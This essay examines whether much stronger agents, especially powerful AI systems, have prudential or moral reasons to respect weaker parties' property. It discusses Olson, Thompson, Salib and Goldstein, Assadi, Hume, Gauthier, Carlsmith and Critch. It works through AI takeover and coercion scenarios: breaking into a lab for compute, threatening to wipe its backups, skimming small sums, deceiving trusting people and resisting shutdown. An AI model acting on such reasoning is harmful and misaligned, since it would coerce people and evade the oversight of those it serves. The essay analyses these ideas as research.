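Suppose a small agent makes datasets that sell for $1 each. Making *q* of them in a year costs *q*²/200 dollars, because good material gets harder to find. Left alone, the agent makes 100, spends $50 and keeps $50. If it expects a stronger agent to seize a share *t* of whatever it makes, each dataset earns it 1 − *t* dollars, and it maximizes its profit by making 100(1 − *t*).

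| Share it expects to lose | Datasets made | Taker gets | Maker keeps after costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | $0 | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| A quarter | 75 | $18.75 | $28.13 | $46.88 |
| Half | 50 | $25.00 | $12.50 | $37.50 |
| Three-quarters | 25 | $18.75 | $3.13 | $21.88 |
| All | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If the maker expects the taker to seize everything, the taker gets nothing. The taker profits most by taking half. The maker is then $37.50 worse off than if it had been left alone, while the taker gains only $25. The other $12.50 is lost because some datasets that were worth making are never made.

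If the maker produces 100 datasets without expecting a seizure, the taker can seize all of them for four times its best regular income, but can surprise the maker like this only once.

The economist Mancur Olson used a similar contrast in "Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development" (1993) to explain why people might prefer a tyrant to a succession of gangs. A roving bandit takes everything, since whatever it leaves will go to the next gang. A stationary bandit settles down, keeps other bandits out and takes a regular share. It leaves people enough to make work worthwhile, and it may pay for order and roads, because it gets a share of the extra output. Olson's example was a Chinese warlord of the 1920s, Feng Yu-hsiang, whose subjects seem to have preferred him to the roving band he defeated. But a king who expects to lose his throne next month has the same reason as a roving bandit to take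 everything now.

Let δ be the taker's discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it values a gain next year compared with the same gain now. If it takes half of the 50 datasets every year, its total gain is worth 25 + 25δ + 25δ² + …, which equals 25/(1 − δ). In any year it could instead seize all 50 and get nothing afterwards. With these figures, it does at least as well by restraining itself if δ is at least 1/2.

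This kind of restraint can still leave the maker with almost nothing. Suppose the taker demands a fixed $49 a year however much the maker produces. The maker still does best by making 100 datasets, so it pays $49 and keeps $1. Output doesn't fall, and the taker gets nearly twice what it would by seizing half. The taker needs to know the maker's costs, which a more capable agent is better at estimating, and the maker has to trust the taker not to raise its demand next year. The loss of output is therefore a reason for a more capable agent to change how it takes, but only sometimes a reason to take less.

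### A price that reflects a threat

A stronger agent may never need to take anything, because the other side knows it could. In the simplest version of John Nash's bargaining theory, two parties who can pay each other each get what they would have had without a deal, called the disagreement point, plus half of the total gain from the deal.

A night of the laboratory's compute is worth $400 to the laboratory and $900 to an agent. If the laboratory can safely refuse to sell, it keeps compute worth $400 without a deal and the agent gets nothing, so splitting the $500 gain from trade equally gives a price of $650. If the agent can break in, at a cost of $300 in effort and risk, then when talks fail it takes the compute and gains $600, while the laboratory gets nothing. A deal saves the $300 cost of breaking in, and if they split that saving equally, the agent pays $150.

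In this example, the price is half of what it would cost the agent to take the compute, as long as taking it is profitable. Better security therefore helps the laboratory even if it can't stop the agent. If breaking in cost $600, the price would rise to $300.

The laboratory was coerced into accepting $150 for something worth $400 to it, so it did not consent, even though it appears in the contract as a willing seller. An agent that wants real consent must make it safe for the laboratory to refuse, perhaps by giving up its own access before making an offer.

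*Equilibrium in the Jungle Edgeworth Box* (Houba and Luttens, 2025) combines the jungle with this sort of bargaining. In its model, the stronger of two agents can rearrange some holdings by force, and then the two may trade. Houba and Luttens conclude that the stronger agent rarely seizes the same holdings before trading as it would in a pure jungle, because it also considers how coercion will affect the bargain.

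That can make a destructive threat worthwhile. Suppose that for another $50 the agent could also wipe the laboratory's backups, which would cost the laboratory $100. Wiping them would not benefit the agent, but threatening to do so changes the disagreement point to $550 for the agent and −$100 for the laboratory. A deal is now worth $450 more than no deal, and the laboratory's half of that leaves it with −$100 + $225 = $125. The threat has saved the agent $25. It works only if the laboratory believes the agent would carry it out, even though by then the agent would do better to take only the compute.

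### Thompson's superintelligence

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) applies bandit economics to an AI system far more capable than people. The AI gives no weight to human welfare and wants to make paperclips, so it needs zinc, which humans own. Thompson first assumes that humans can defend themselves, then weakens their position step by step.

At first humans can punish theft. The superintelligence gets *S* if it steals with impunity, *E* if it buys the zinc, and −*P* if it steals and humans punish it, where *S* > *E* > −*P*. Humans lose *H* if they let a theft go and *C* if they punish it, so they will punish it only if *C* is less than *H*. The superintelligence foresees this, so it buys when the threat of punishment is credible and steals when it isn't. Small thefts may therefore go unpunished. An agent that took a few cents from each of a million accounts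 might be safe if every owner had to pursue it alone.

Next, the superintelligence is too strong to punish, but humans can move to territory that a rival superintelligence controls. The game now repeats. If the local one steals everything, it gets *S* once. People then leave, and it gets only a smaller amount *s* in each later period. If it skims, it gets *T* every period, where *S* > *T* > *s*. It skims if

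δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

The right-hand side is the stronger agent's gain today from taking everything, and the left-hand side is its discounted loss from the next period onward. For the dataset maker, *S* = 50, *T* = 25 and *s* = 0, which again gives δ ≥ 1/2. Moving helps only if some rival takes less, so it wouldn't protect people from superintelligences that colluded.

If people can't leave, the same inequality applies, but *s* is low because people who have lost everything produce less. Thompson takes from Olson the idea of an "encompassing interest", which a ruler has when its income depends on everyone's output. He expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan, but that doesn't seem to be enough to make it patient. An agent that expects its developer to replace it next month has little future income to protect, and one that could use resources to grow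 rapidly would rather have them now.

The assumption that *T* is greater than *s* is just as important. If the superintelligence could seize the mines and run them better than people do, *s* might be greater than *T*, and it would then do better by stealing at every discount factor. Thompson replies in a footnote that it might still leave mining to people because its own processing time would be worth more elsewhere. But people also use land and energy. If those were worth more to the superintelligence than people's work, it would have no economic reason to leave them to people.

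In Thompson's last case, the superintelligence gets a single chance to take from humans and has no later income to protect. If people have built up a large stock of zinc, it steals the stock, so they make only enough to live on. Stealing that little is worth less to it than *I*, what it gets by ignoring them. It can, however, pay in advance for zinc that people will make later. With β as its discount factor for the wait, it does so if

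β*E* ≥ *I*

If the zinc is worth 50 to the superintelligence after payment and ignoring people is worth 40, β must be at least 0.8. Thompson adapts this model from Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa. The game ends when people deliver the zinc, so the superintelligence can't take its payment back. This assumption is reasonable if it paid with medicine that patients have already taken, but less so if it paid with gold.

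Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three failures at once: humans can't credibly punish theft, they can't leave, and the superintelligence doesn't care enough about the future. The first two are linked, because an agent that becomes strong enough to ignore punishment has probably also become better at keeping people from leaving. With a single very strong agent, the outcome then depends almost entirely on how much it cares about the future and whether human output is worth having.

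### Making trade worth more than war

In Thompson's account, humans can do little to a superintelligence once it is strong enough. Salib and Goldstein consider moderately powerful AI systems, which might win or lose a conflict with humans. Both sides have a reason to strike first. A company that owns an AI system with the wrong goals wants to shut it down or retrain it, and the law supports the company. If the company succeeds, the system can't pursue those goals.

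Salib and Goldstein describe a prisoner's dilemma in which each side chooses whether to attack or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Whatever one side does, the other does better by attacking, so both attack and end up with a third of what they would have had if both had held back.

A treaty between the two sides wouldn't be enforceable, because a successful attack could leave no court to hear the case. Small contracts are enforceable, such as one in which an AI system might develop a vaccine in return for computing time. Without enforcement, each party would prefer to take what the other promised and give nothing back. If courts make a party that breaks the contract pay damages, both do better by keeping it, and each gains 3. A successful attack gains 5,000, but after 1,667 such exchanges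 each side has gained 5,001.

AI systems would also need property rights, since otherwise anyone could confiscate what they earned. They would need the right to sue for damage as well. If people could destroy an AI system whenever they liked, their offers to it would resemble threats, like the agent's offer to the laboratory it could break into.

The sum of 5,001 leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just require more exchanges, but that is true only if the parties are very patient. Even an endless series of exchanges is worth only 3/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor from one exchange to the next, and this exceeds 5,000 only if δ is greater than 0.9994. Parties who trade daily can therefore discount the future by up to about 20% a year, but those who trade monthly can discount it by less than 1% a year. Larger gains from each exchange would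 loosen this limit a lot, so the result depends on the assumed payoffs more than it seems to.

Peace also isn't guaranteed when the condition holds. If the other side is going to attack, attacking still gives 1,000 and trading gives nothing. Contract rights turn the prisoner's dilemma into a game with two stable outcomes, one where both sides trade and one where both attack. Trade lasts only if each side expects the other to keep trading, so a dispute or a false alarm could start a war that neither wanted.

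There is some evidence that trade discourages violence among people. Salib and Goldstein cite a randomised trial in which Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But these traders weren't dealing with people far more capable than they were. Salib and Goldstein also accept that their proposal stops working if human labour loses all value to AI systems and nothing else is left to trade.

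### Why a middling agent might protect a weaker one

Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that owners could be safe even if nobody wants their labour. He points out that Alaskans own about $1 trillion of property. The other 49 states could change the Constitution and take it, and would win any war over it. He thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would wonder who was next. People would invest and work less, and even states whose property was safe would find less to buy.

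In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi describes to Daniel Filan an imagined future with humans at the bottom and three kinds of AI systems above them. The weakest kind still works and has savings, but it can see that newer systems will one day make it obsolete. If the stronger systems take everything from humans, it has reason to fear the same treatment, so it should defend human property out of self-interest.

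Filan objects that humans and these AI systems may not be alike in the way the Alaskans and their neighbours are. Everyone who does useful work could agree to respect one another's property rights and remove them only from those who produce nothing. This wouldn't reduce investment, because the victims weren't contributing anything.

Assadi answers that even a productive agent may not stay productive. A rule that lets others take from the useless threatens anyone who expects to live on savings, including an AI system that expects newer ones to replace it. This is a good answer to Filan's proposal as he first puts it, but it works less well if the most capable systems don't expect to become obsolete, perhaps because they can upgrade themselves indefinitely. Filan supposes that such systems do 60% of the work and weaker AI systems do the other 40%. Assadi thinks the weaker systems might strike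 or demand higher wages if they saw the strong ones take from humans. Filan replies that the strong systems could seize the weaker ones' computers and run copies of themselves there, which no human conqueror could do. Assadi says the weaker systems could destroy those computers first.

The productive agents might all believe that only humans would ever lose their property, in which case an ageing AI system would have no reason to worry about its own. Assadi doubts that AI systems would divide the world into humans and AIs, since firms and countries are likely to contain both humans and many kinds of AI. He thinks that denying AI systems rights would make this division more likely by giving them a common grievance. That is plausible, but it means that weaker owners' safety depends on whether stronger agents think a seizure would set a precedent for taking their own property.

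His economic evidence is also weaker than he suggests. He says that industrial output fell by 80% after the Bolsheviks began seizing farms and factories in 1918. But Russia was also fighting a civil war and had just left a world war, so the seizures can't explain the whole fall.

Filan and Assadi then discuss conquests, which more closely resemble the case of a much stronger newcomer. Assadi argues that conquerors seldom took everything. The Spanish let members of the Aztec royal family become nobles, and some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule. He recounts that the Mongols considered killing the Chinese they had conquered and turning the country into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax it instead. These conquerors behaved more like stationary bandits than like neighbours who respected property.

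The Cherokee are a harder case for the argument that taking is imprudent. Assadi says that Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming and give up most of their land through partly coerced sales. Many Cherokee did take up such farming, but settlers invaded their land anyway, and Andrew Jackson's government expelled them. Assadi considers the expulsion irrational as well as wrong, because it showed other tribes that the United States would break its agreements. Assadi may be right, but the prospect of more expensive wars didn't stop Jackson, and the argument protects the weaker side only if the stronger side acts on it.

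Filan also worries that property rights are hard to restore once someone breaks them, so it may take only one AI system to start breaking them. He suggests that each system might have a 0.5% chance of doing this. With 200 independent systems, the chance that at least one would is about 63%. Assadi agrees that this is concerning and hopes that AI systems would police one another.

Assadi offers Tasmania as his best candidate for a case where taking everything was rational. In the nineteenth century, British colonists killed many Aboriginal Tasmanians and took the whole island, and the government removed most of the survivors to a settlement where many died. Assadi attributes this partly to an enormous gap in technology and partly to the lack of a common legal system or any Tasmanian authority to negotiate with. He therefore wants AI systems to join human property systems while the gap between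 them and humans is still small. He accepts that this wouldn't restrain a single system that rapidly outgrew everyone else, since it would need nobody's cooperation.

### Imprudent is not the same as wrong

These arguments address when taking is imprudent, not when it is wrong. Thompson accepts that a superintelligence with an encompassing interest might enslave people, and observes that a patient owner would feed and educate them if that raised their output. In the podcast, Assadi calls Jefferson's plan economically rational and adds, "I'm not saying it was just." A stationary bandit who leaves farmers half the harvest makes a good investment, but the farmers can still object to his taking the other half.

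Suppose the agent in the savings case will shut down tonight, nobody will discover what it did, and it wants the money for itself. It has no reputation to protect and no future trade to lose, so these arguments give it no reason to leave the account alone. The owner's claim to her money is just as strong as before, unless justice depends on what each side can gain from the other's restraint, a view often attributed to David Hume and David Gauthier.

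Taking can also be imprudent without being wrong. If an agent drains a delivery robot to keep a patient's ventilator running, the company may start routing its robots away from the hospital, which may then wait longer for its parcels. Those delays don't make the taking wrong, because the patient needed the power.

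## Whether justice binds agents of very unequal power

David Hume thought that people owe each other justice, by which he mainly meant respect for property, only because both sides gain from it. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he argues that rules of property would be pointless if everything were plentiful, and that people may set them aside when a famine threatens their survival. He then considers what would happen if one side were so weak that neither its restraint nor its anger mattered to the other.

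### Hume's creatures

Hume imagines a rational species that lives among people but is so much weaker "both of body and mind" that it could never resist us or make us feel its resentment. He says the laws of humanity would require us to treat these creatures gently, but we would owe them no justice and they could have no property against us. They would have to hand over whatever we wanted and would keep the rest only because we let them. Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, reads this controversial passage as adding rough equality of power to the conditions of justice.

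An agent bound only by Hume's laws of humanity could take a laboratory's compute as long as it wasn't cruel about it. It might warn the researchers first so that they could save their work, but they would have no right to refuse, because a duty to be kind limits only how the agent takes the compute.

*Hume on Resentment* points out that Hume's creatures can obey orders, give up possessions and resent their inferior status. So they already control things and mind losing them, and lack only the power to make anyone regret taking their possessions.

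Hume's exception depends on power more than on good judgement. An excellent forecaster without access to anyone's accounts can't dominate anybody. The exception also covers only creatures that could never resist, even under extreme provocation. Few people could resist a bank on their own, but they have courts, votes and one another. Hume notes that men in many countries have been strong enough together to deny women property, but that women have commonly broken up this alliance. He also writes that Europeans' superiority over Native Americans "tempted us to imagine" that we stood above them as we stand above animals, and to abandon justice and even humanity. His wording suggests that the Europeans overestimated the gap, and a powerful AI agent could make the same mistake. But an agent that needed nobody, and that nobody could harm, would still fall under Hume's exception.

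### Gauthier's bargain

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to show that following moral rules is rational even for an agent that cares about nobody else. He contrasts a straightforward maximiser, which does whatever benefits it most at each moment, with a constrained maximiser, which keeps to fair arrangements with agents it expects to do the same, even when cheating would benefit it more. Gauthier argues that being a constrained maximiser benefits an agent because others can partly see what kind of agent they are dealing with and refuse to cooperate with cheats.

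Suppose two agents can each respect the other's resources or take them. If both show respect, each gets 2. If both take, each gets 1. If only one takes, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Suppose also that everyone else is a constrained maximiser. A sincere agent persuades others to cooperate with probability *p*, and otherwise both sides take, so it can expect 1 + *p*. An agent that only pretends to be sincere fools others with probability *q* and can expect 1 + 2*q*. Sincerity therefore pays if

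*p* > 2*q*

If only half of the others are constrained maximisers, a cheat will sometimes fool a sincere agent, and *p* has to be more than 3*q*.

This result gives little protection against a very capable deceiver, because an AI agent has less reason to deal honestly with people who are easier to fool. For example, if people trust a sincere agent 90% of the time and a pretender 60% of the time, the sincere agent's expected payoff is 1.9 and the pretender's is 2.2.

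Gauthier also has to say what each party may bring to a bargain, since otherwise a thief could bargain with stolen goods. His proviso forbids bettering one's own position by worsening someone else's, compared with how each would have fared without the other. Suppose an agent rents the last idle processors before a laboratory can. It would have had those processors even if the laboratory had never existed, so it hasn't gained at the laboratory's expense in Gauthier's sense. If it instead seizes processors that the laboratory built, it gains only because the laboratory built them, and the proviso forbids the seizure. The proviso doesn't require the agent to help a laboratory that is already failing.

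Gauthier's proviso gives owners something like a right to refuse, even before any agreement. But it binds agents only towards those they hope to cooperate with. Gauthier accepts that animals and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. He also concedes that his argument for the proviso assumes equally rational parties, and that a large technological advantage breaks this assumption. A weaker party may then do best to accept terms that violate the proviso.

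Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, objects that Gauthier's theory ties an agent's moral standing too closely to its power. In his example, two men called Big and Little can each create one happy day for himself or two for the other. If they cooperate, each gets two. But Big could get three by burning Little alive, and if Big is selfish, the theory gives him no reason not to. If Little had less to offer, a smaller reward would be enough to make Big burn him, and if Little had nothing to offer, he would have no protection.

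Carlsmith also asks why an agent should keep a bargain it would have made in a situation it was never in, which is the problem Ronald Dworkin raised about hypothetical contracts. He thinks Gauthier gives the wrong kind of reason for behaving well. On Gauthier's view, someone who beats up a homeless man for fun has made a complicated mistake about his own interests, but most people would say the act is wrong because of what it does to the man. Carlsmith still thinks that a willingness to keep agreements one would have made could prevent wars between agents that have something to offer each other, but he wouldn't rely on it to protect the weak from the strong.

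### Whether mutual advantage can protect the weak

The Vulnerability Objection is the complaint that any theory abandons the weak if it treats justice as a system of rules that people follow for mutual advantage. *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (Vanderschraaf, 2011) discusses this objection. Vanderschraaf has since developed his own theory of this kind in a book, *Strategic Justice*. *Sharing with the vulnerable?* (Eriksson, 2022) describes that theory as identifying justice with the principles that rational, self-interested agents would choose for problems where their interests partly conflict.

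Sugden (2021) reports in *Hume’s theory of justice and Vanderschraaf’s Vulnerablity Objection* that Vanderschraaf thinks many existing theories, including Hume's, fail to answer the Vulnerability Objection. Sugden says Vanderschraaf counts people as vulnerable if they are "unable through their own efforts to contribute to the cooperative ...". Slaves contribute a great deal but may still be powerless to resist, so a theory could protect people who can't contribute without protecting those who can't fight back.

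Vanderschraaf answers the objection with a repeated game in which some players can provide help and others can only receive it. The providers may do best to help even those who can never repay them, because other players could later withhold help from a provider who refuses.

Similar reasoning applies to leaving other agents' resources alone. Suppose that when an agent takes an unguarded block of processors, it gains 1 and the owner loses 5. In each period, a typical agent has a one-half chance of finding someone else's block unguarded and a one-quarter chance of leaving its own unguarded. Half of the unguarded blocks it finds belong to agents too weak to take anything from anyone. Everyone follows an inclusive rule that protects all unguarded blocks except those of agents that have broken the rule.

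An agent that breaks this rule gains 1 immediately. From then on, it gains 0.5 per period on average by taking other agents' blocks and loses 1.25 because others take its own, a net loss of 0.75. If δ is its discount factor from one period to the next, it does at least as well by keeping the rule if

0.75δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1

which means that δ must be at least 4/7, or about 0.57. The weak agents are then safe, although they offer nothing in return and can't punish anyone.

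This works only if the agents expect to keep meeting and care enough about the future. They must also find out about thefts from the weak and treat them as seriously as other thefts. Each agent that might take something must also have something to lose. An agent too strong for anyone to rob could gain 0.5 every period by taking, and it would have no reason to stop, however much it cared about the future.

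Self-interest also doesn't favour the inclusive rule over a narrower one that protects only agents able to retaliate. An agent that broke the narrower rule would lose a net 1 per period instead of 0.75, because it was already free to take from the weak. The narrower rule therefore holds whenever δ is at least 1/2, so some agents too impatient to keep the inclusive rule would keep this one. It also makes each strong agent 0.25 per period better off by letting it take from the weak.

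*Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* distinguishes the objection that a mutual-advantage theory can't possibly protect the vulnerable from the objection that its protection depends on circumstances. One example like Vanderschraaf's is enough to answer the first. On the second, the paper accepts that mutual-advantage theorists can't guarantee protection, and a guarantee is what matters most to someone facing a much stronger agent.

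### Rights that don't depend on strength

Kant's ethics protects weaker agents from stronger ones, at least in principle. In *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argues that nobody may use a rational being merely as a means to someone else's ends. He says that the victim of a lying promise couldn't possibly agree to the way the liar is treating him, and that attacks on people's freedom and property conflict with the principle even more clearly. The principle applies however weak the victim is, so Kant could require European settlers to get a contract from peoples who had little chance of keeping them out.

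Kant's principle applies to all rational beings, so it could protect an AI agent as well as a person. It would also bind a very capable AI agent, if that agent is rational in Kant's sense. A rational being in this sense must be able to set its own ends and act on principles it can endorse, which takes more than skill at planning. It isn't clear which AI agents, if any, can do this.

T. M. Scanlon gives a different account in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), on which an act is wrong if any set of principles that allowed it could reasonably be rejected by someone. An objection gains weight from the burden a principle would place on the person who raises it, not from what she could do if she didn't get her way.

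If a principle let abler agents take whatever they can use better, holders could object that they would never be able to plan, because any abler agent could interrupt them. An abler agent could object to the opposite principle because it would sometimes have to ask and be refused. In the savings case, where an agent moves a person's money without asking her, her objection is clearly stronger. In the emergency case, a patient who will die without power has a much stronger objection than a company that delivers a parcel late. Scanlon's approach seems to support a right to refuse with an exception for emergencies, like the one courts made for ships that needed docks in a storm.

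Scanlon's and Kant's accounts may not motivate an agent that is indifferent to others. Scanlon appeals to people's wish to be able to justify themselves to others, which an AI system that wants only paperclips might lack. Kant thinks that reason requires respect for others, but many philosophers doubt that he proved it. Gauthier tried to give even an indifferent agent a reason to behave well, but his theory leaves out those with nothing to offer. Kant and Scanlon have the better approach to deciding what is just, because a burglar's indifference doesn't make a burglary just. But their arguments help predict what a very powerful agent will do only if the agent accepts them.

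### Respecting agents with other aims

An agent might instead respect others because it cares about what they want. In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), Carlsmith argues that this is an important part of ordinary human ethics. Clippy is an imaginary AI system that kills everyone and turns the universe into paperclips. Carlsmith observes that a utilitarian with enough power might also dismantle everyone to build whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. Most people wouldn't do this even if they could, which he attributes to niceness. A nice agent gives other agents' preferences some weight for their own sake. If aliens don't want to die, that is a reason not to kill them, even if their values seem pointless to us.

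Niceness also includes respect for boundaries. Carlsmith pictures the world divided into regions that different agents properly control, such as their bodies, homes and possessions. A meddling preference is a preference about what someone else does inside her own region. Carlsmith imagines kind, law-abiding people whose main ambition is to fill their houses with paperclips. A liberal society leaves them alone, as it does stamp collectors, even if everyone else considers the hobby a waste. An agent that takes a rival's compute because the rival's project looks worthless is acting on a meddling preference, even if it also wants to help patients.

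Boundaries don't protect everything that happens inside them. Carlsmith agrees that outsiders may stop someone from torturing a child at home, and thinks the same will apply to people who torture digital minds on their own computers. But such interventions usually respond to another boundary violation, since the child has boundaries too, whereas using resources badly isn't a violation. Carlsmith thinks that someone who woke up in a civilisation of peaceful paperclip-makers, who didn't suffer but weren't very happy either, should mostly leave them alone, even if strong enough to take over.

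Carlsmith then supposes that the people who like paperclips become more powerful than everyone else combined, entirely through honest trade. Everyone else keeps ample property, but most of the resources in distant galaxies will go into paperclips. He would consider this a catastrophic waste, but he thinks it differs from killing people and taking their things, and doesn't justify the violence one may use against an invader. The galaxies belong to nobody yet, so the two sides are competing for them. Competing for unclaimed resources is therefore different from taking someone's property, although either may determine how much of the future serves each side's goals.

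Carlsmith admits that he has no settled account of when something becomes someone's. He asks whether wild animals have rights to their territory, and whether a government may tax rich agents that want paperclips to help poor ones that want staples. He doesn't claim that all kinds of agents would converge on this ethic. He also notes that boundaries are often useful because they let agents of broadly comparable power live together without fighting. When one agent is far stronger, the others' safety depends largely on whether it actually has the ethic, as it does for Hume's creatures. But Carlsmith wants more than gentle treatment from the stronger agent. He wants it to respect the others' decisions even when it thinks they are mistaken.

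### Critch's argument that stealing is bad

Andrew Critch (2026), in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, argues that very different kinds of agents would converge on at least one judgement about taking. He defines stealing as violating the "resource boundaries" of an agent or subsystem capable of mutual coordination, without its permission and in a way that predictably upsets expectations about who controls what.

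Critch's definition of stealing covers less than taking without consent. A tax that everyone expects isn't stealing, even if some taxpayers never agreed to it. Critch also leaves out stable predation and parasitism, because they follow an expected pattern. For the same reason, the definition might exclude a stationary bandit who takes half of every harvest, since the farmers know what to expect. He partly addresses this problem when he asks whether agents should avoid coercive violations of boundaries as well as surprising ones, and prefer "bargaining, consent, and clear signaling over unilateral seizure". He expects the shared answer to be that this is good.

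His argument relies on the economist Thomas Schelling's findings about coordination without communication. Suppose two people have agreed to meet in Paris tomorrow but have not settled where or when, and they cannot contact each other. Each may well go to the Eiffel Tower at noon, because it is the most obvious choice and each expects the other to see that. A Schelling point is an answer that people settle on in this way.

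Critch does the same with moral questions. The Schelling version of a question *Q* for a population *P*, which he writes as S(*P*, *Q*), asks which answer would be the most common if:

- each member answered separately, with little or no communication
- everyone was trying to give the most common answer
- everyone knew this, knew that the others knew it, and so on.

If people all had to give the same answer to whether Asia is big, they would easily settle on "yes", even though they might otherwise disagree because it isn't clear what to compare it with. Critch adds that when a wrong guess carries a penalty, a larger group can make people more willing to guess. The most common answer is easier to predict in a large group, so more people take part, which makes everyone more confident still.

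For his moral questions, the population includes members of every plausible kind of intelligent civilisation. They have no shared history or landmarks, so they have to rely on reasons simple enough for any of them to find. Critch argues in five steps that they would call stealing bad:

1. The case against stealing is easy to make. Anything that has plans and an internal structure needs some of its resources to stay where it expects them, and stealing disrupts this. Most civilisations, weighted by population, would therefore develop some norm against it.
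2. The case for stealing is hard to make. If a civilisation openly encouraged it, every part would have to spend heavily on guarding itself against every other part. The exceptions are civilisations whose parts make no plans of their own, or that mean something else by "stealing".
3. Intelligent beings can easily notice this difference.
4. Anyone trying to give the most common answer will expect others to notice it too, and to expect the same of everyone else. The simpler case therefore becomes the obvious one to settle on.
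5. So "stealing is bad" is the answer they would converge on.

The first step works at many scales. The chemical pathways in a cell can't interfere with each other too much if the cell is to live, and programs on a computer have to leave each other's memory alone. Critch thinks civilisations could form larger groups on the same basis. He argues similarly that mutually beneficial trade is good.

Critch treats "stealing is bad" as a pro tanto judgement, which counts against an act without forbidding it, and he doesn't expect easy agreement about exceptions such as war, self-defence and emergencies. His conclusion is about what agents would answer, which isn't the same as what is good. Agents may also recognise a norm without endorsing or obeying it. Critch says that in some communities where he grew up, everyone knew the expected answer about premarital sex was "bad", although most people were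 having it.

He also accepts that a simple argument can mislead. Suppose 10% of the population would call something good for a simple reason, 20% would call it bad for another simple reason, and 70% would call it good for a reason too complicated for us to follow. We might wrongly guess that the shared answer was "bad". So he can't rule out that a longer argument would overturn his conclusion about stealing.

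The first two steps depend heavily on the definition, because an act that upsets everyone's expectations is almost bound to look disruptive. Critch replies that the starting point has to be simple, and that the interesting part is how agents would converge on it. But convergence adds only that other agents would give the same answer. Critch thinks this agreement matters to most agents with goals, because following a widely recognised norm makes more partners willing to work with them. However, an agent that doesn't need partners could work out the answer correctly and still take what it wants.

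Power can also influence which answer people settle on. One commenter on the essay pointed out that if you asked passers-by in a dictatorship what should happen to an opponent of the regime, the safe answer might be execution. Distant civilisations may be harder to intimidate, but an agent that controls everyone around it could make its taking of others' resources the accepted norm.

### Stealing from outsiders

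Critch considers civilisations that forbid theft among their own members but steal from everyone else. He argues that they already accept the norm against theft within their own group and could see that larger groups would need it too. One commenter replied that such a civilisation would find his question about stealing unnatural, because it combines two questions with different answers. Its members would converge on "stealing from insiders is bad" and "stealing from outsiders is good". The commenter also thought Critch gave too little weight to bacteria, and to single powers that have consumed their home planets.

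Critch answered that groups relate to one another as members of a group do. Two nations that rob each other lose the benefits of trade and may destroy each other, so the case against stealing also applies between groups. He conceded that if the question were whether to steal from insiders or outsiders, the shared answer might be outsiders, because people deal with them less often.

His answer is convincing for groups that can keep benefiting from each other. It is weaker if one group can take everything the other has, because losing the weaker group might not harm any larger system. The commenter who had raised the objection replied that law enforcement is harder at larger scales, which makes conflict between nations harder to escape than conflict between people. History gives some support to both sides. International law now forbids conquest, but states accepted this only after centuries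 of taking one another's land, and some still take it.

### Wei Dai's coding agents

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money and decision theory, raised a different objection in the discussion of Critch's essay. When he programs with AI agents, he constantly stops those that have gone wrong and reclaims their resources, and the agents do the same to their own sub-agents. He imagined a civilisation organised this way, in which countless agents all share the goals of one central superintelligence. Such a civilisation might think stealing is good, because waiting for permission wastes resources, or it might never think about stealing at all.

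Dai concluded that the norm against stealing depends on two human limitations. First, people can't make others share their values, so they have conflicting aims and a motive to steal. Second, a human thief can use only so much of what he takes, because he can't create loyal agents to use the rest. An advanced AI system might have neither limitation.

Critch asked how often Dai interrupts his agents, counting each token, or small piece of text, that they produce as a chance to interrupt. If Dai intervened after more than half of the tokens, it would make more sense to treat him and the program as one agent, and taking something from a part of oneself isn't stealing. If he intervened only rarely, Critch wanted to know why. Dai thought this missed his point that "stealing is bad" may seem an obvious question only to beings like us. Critch replied that he had chosen stealing because of his work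 on a mathematical account of the boundaries between agents and their environments, not because it matters to humans. "Stealing" was the nearest English word for taking something out through another agent's boundary.

Dai then objected that Critch seemed to assume that all civilisations would try to agree on the same questions. Critch answered that this is only a condition of his thought experiment, and that real agents can work out what the answer would be under that condition without trying to agree on it. That is a fair defence of his definition, but much of Dai's doubt remains, because the answer will do less to guide how civilisations treat each other if most of them would never think to ask the question.

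Another commenter asked why an agent wouldn't help a struggling partner instead of taking its resources. He suggested that ending a coding agent's run seems harmless because the underlying model survives and anyone can start another copy. If training a coding agent took years, as it does with a human programmer, its owner would give it a different task instead. Dai replied that starting again from a known good state is sometimes more efficient than rescuing an agent that has gone off course. Both may be right, since how hard an agent is to replace affects how often anyone would want to end its run. But that doesn't settle who is entitled to end it, just as a customer can't keep a rented van because the company could easily replace it.

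Dai's example is most convincing for transfers within his imagined civilisation. If every part has the same goals, moving resources between them is like moving money between one's own accounts. But he also supposes that the civilisation took over its planet by conquest, or by mergers that others negotiated under threat of war. The later harmony doesn't show that the conquest was just, and accepting a merger to avoid an invasion isn't consent.

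### Very large gaps in power

The last group of objections returns to Hume. One commenter on Critch's essay listed language models, grass, ants, chickens and chimpanzees, and wondered whether norms would stop a massively powerful being from trampling much weaker ones. He thought norms of coordination made obvious sense between agents whose power differs by no more than a few orders of magnitude, and perhaps only between agents that can communicate or change their plans in response to each other. He would need a better argument to extend them to grass. Critch agreed that the norms protect grass much less than people, but warned against treating a very small value as zero.

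Unlike grass, a person can understand an offer, refuse it and keep a promise, however little power she has. She is therefore capable of mutual coordination in Critch's sense. This gives a stronger agent a reason to ask for her consent, though it doesn't force the agent to do so.

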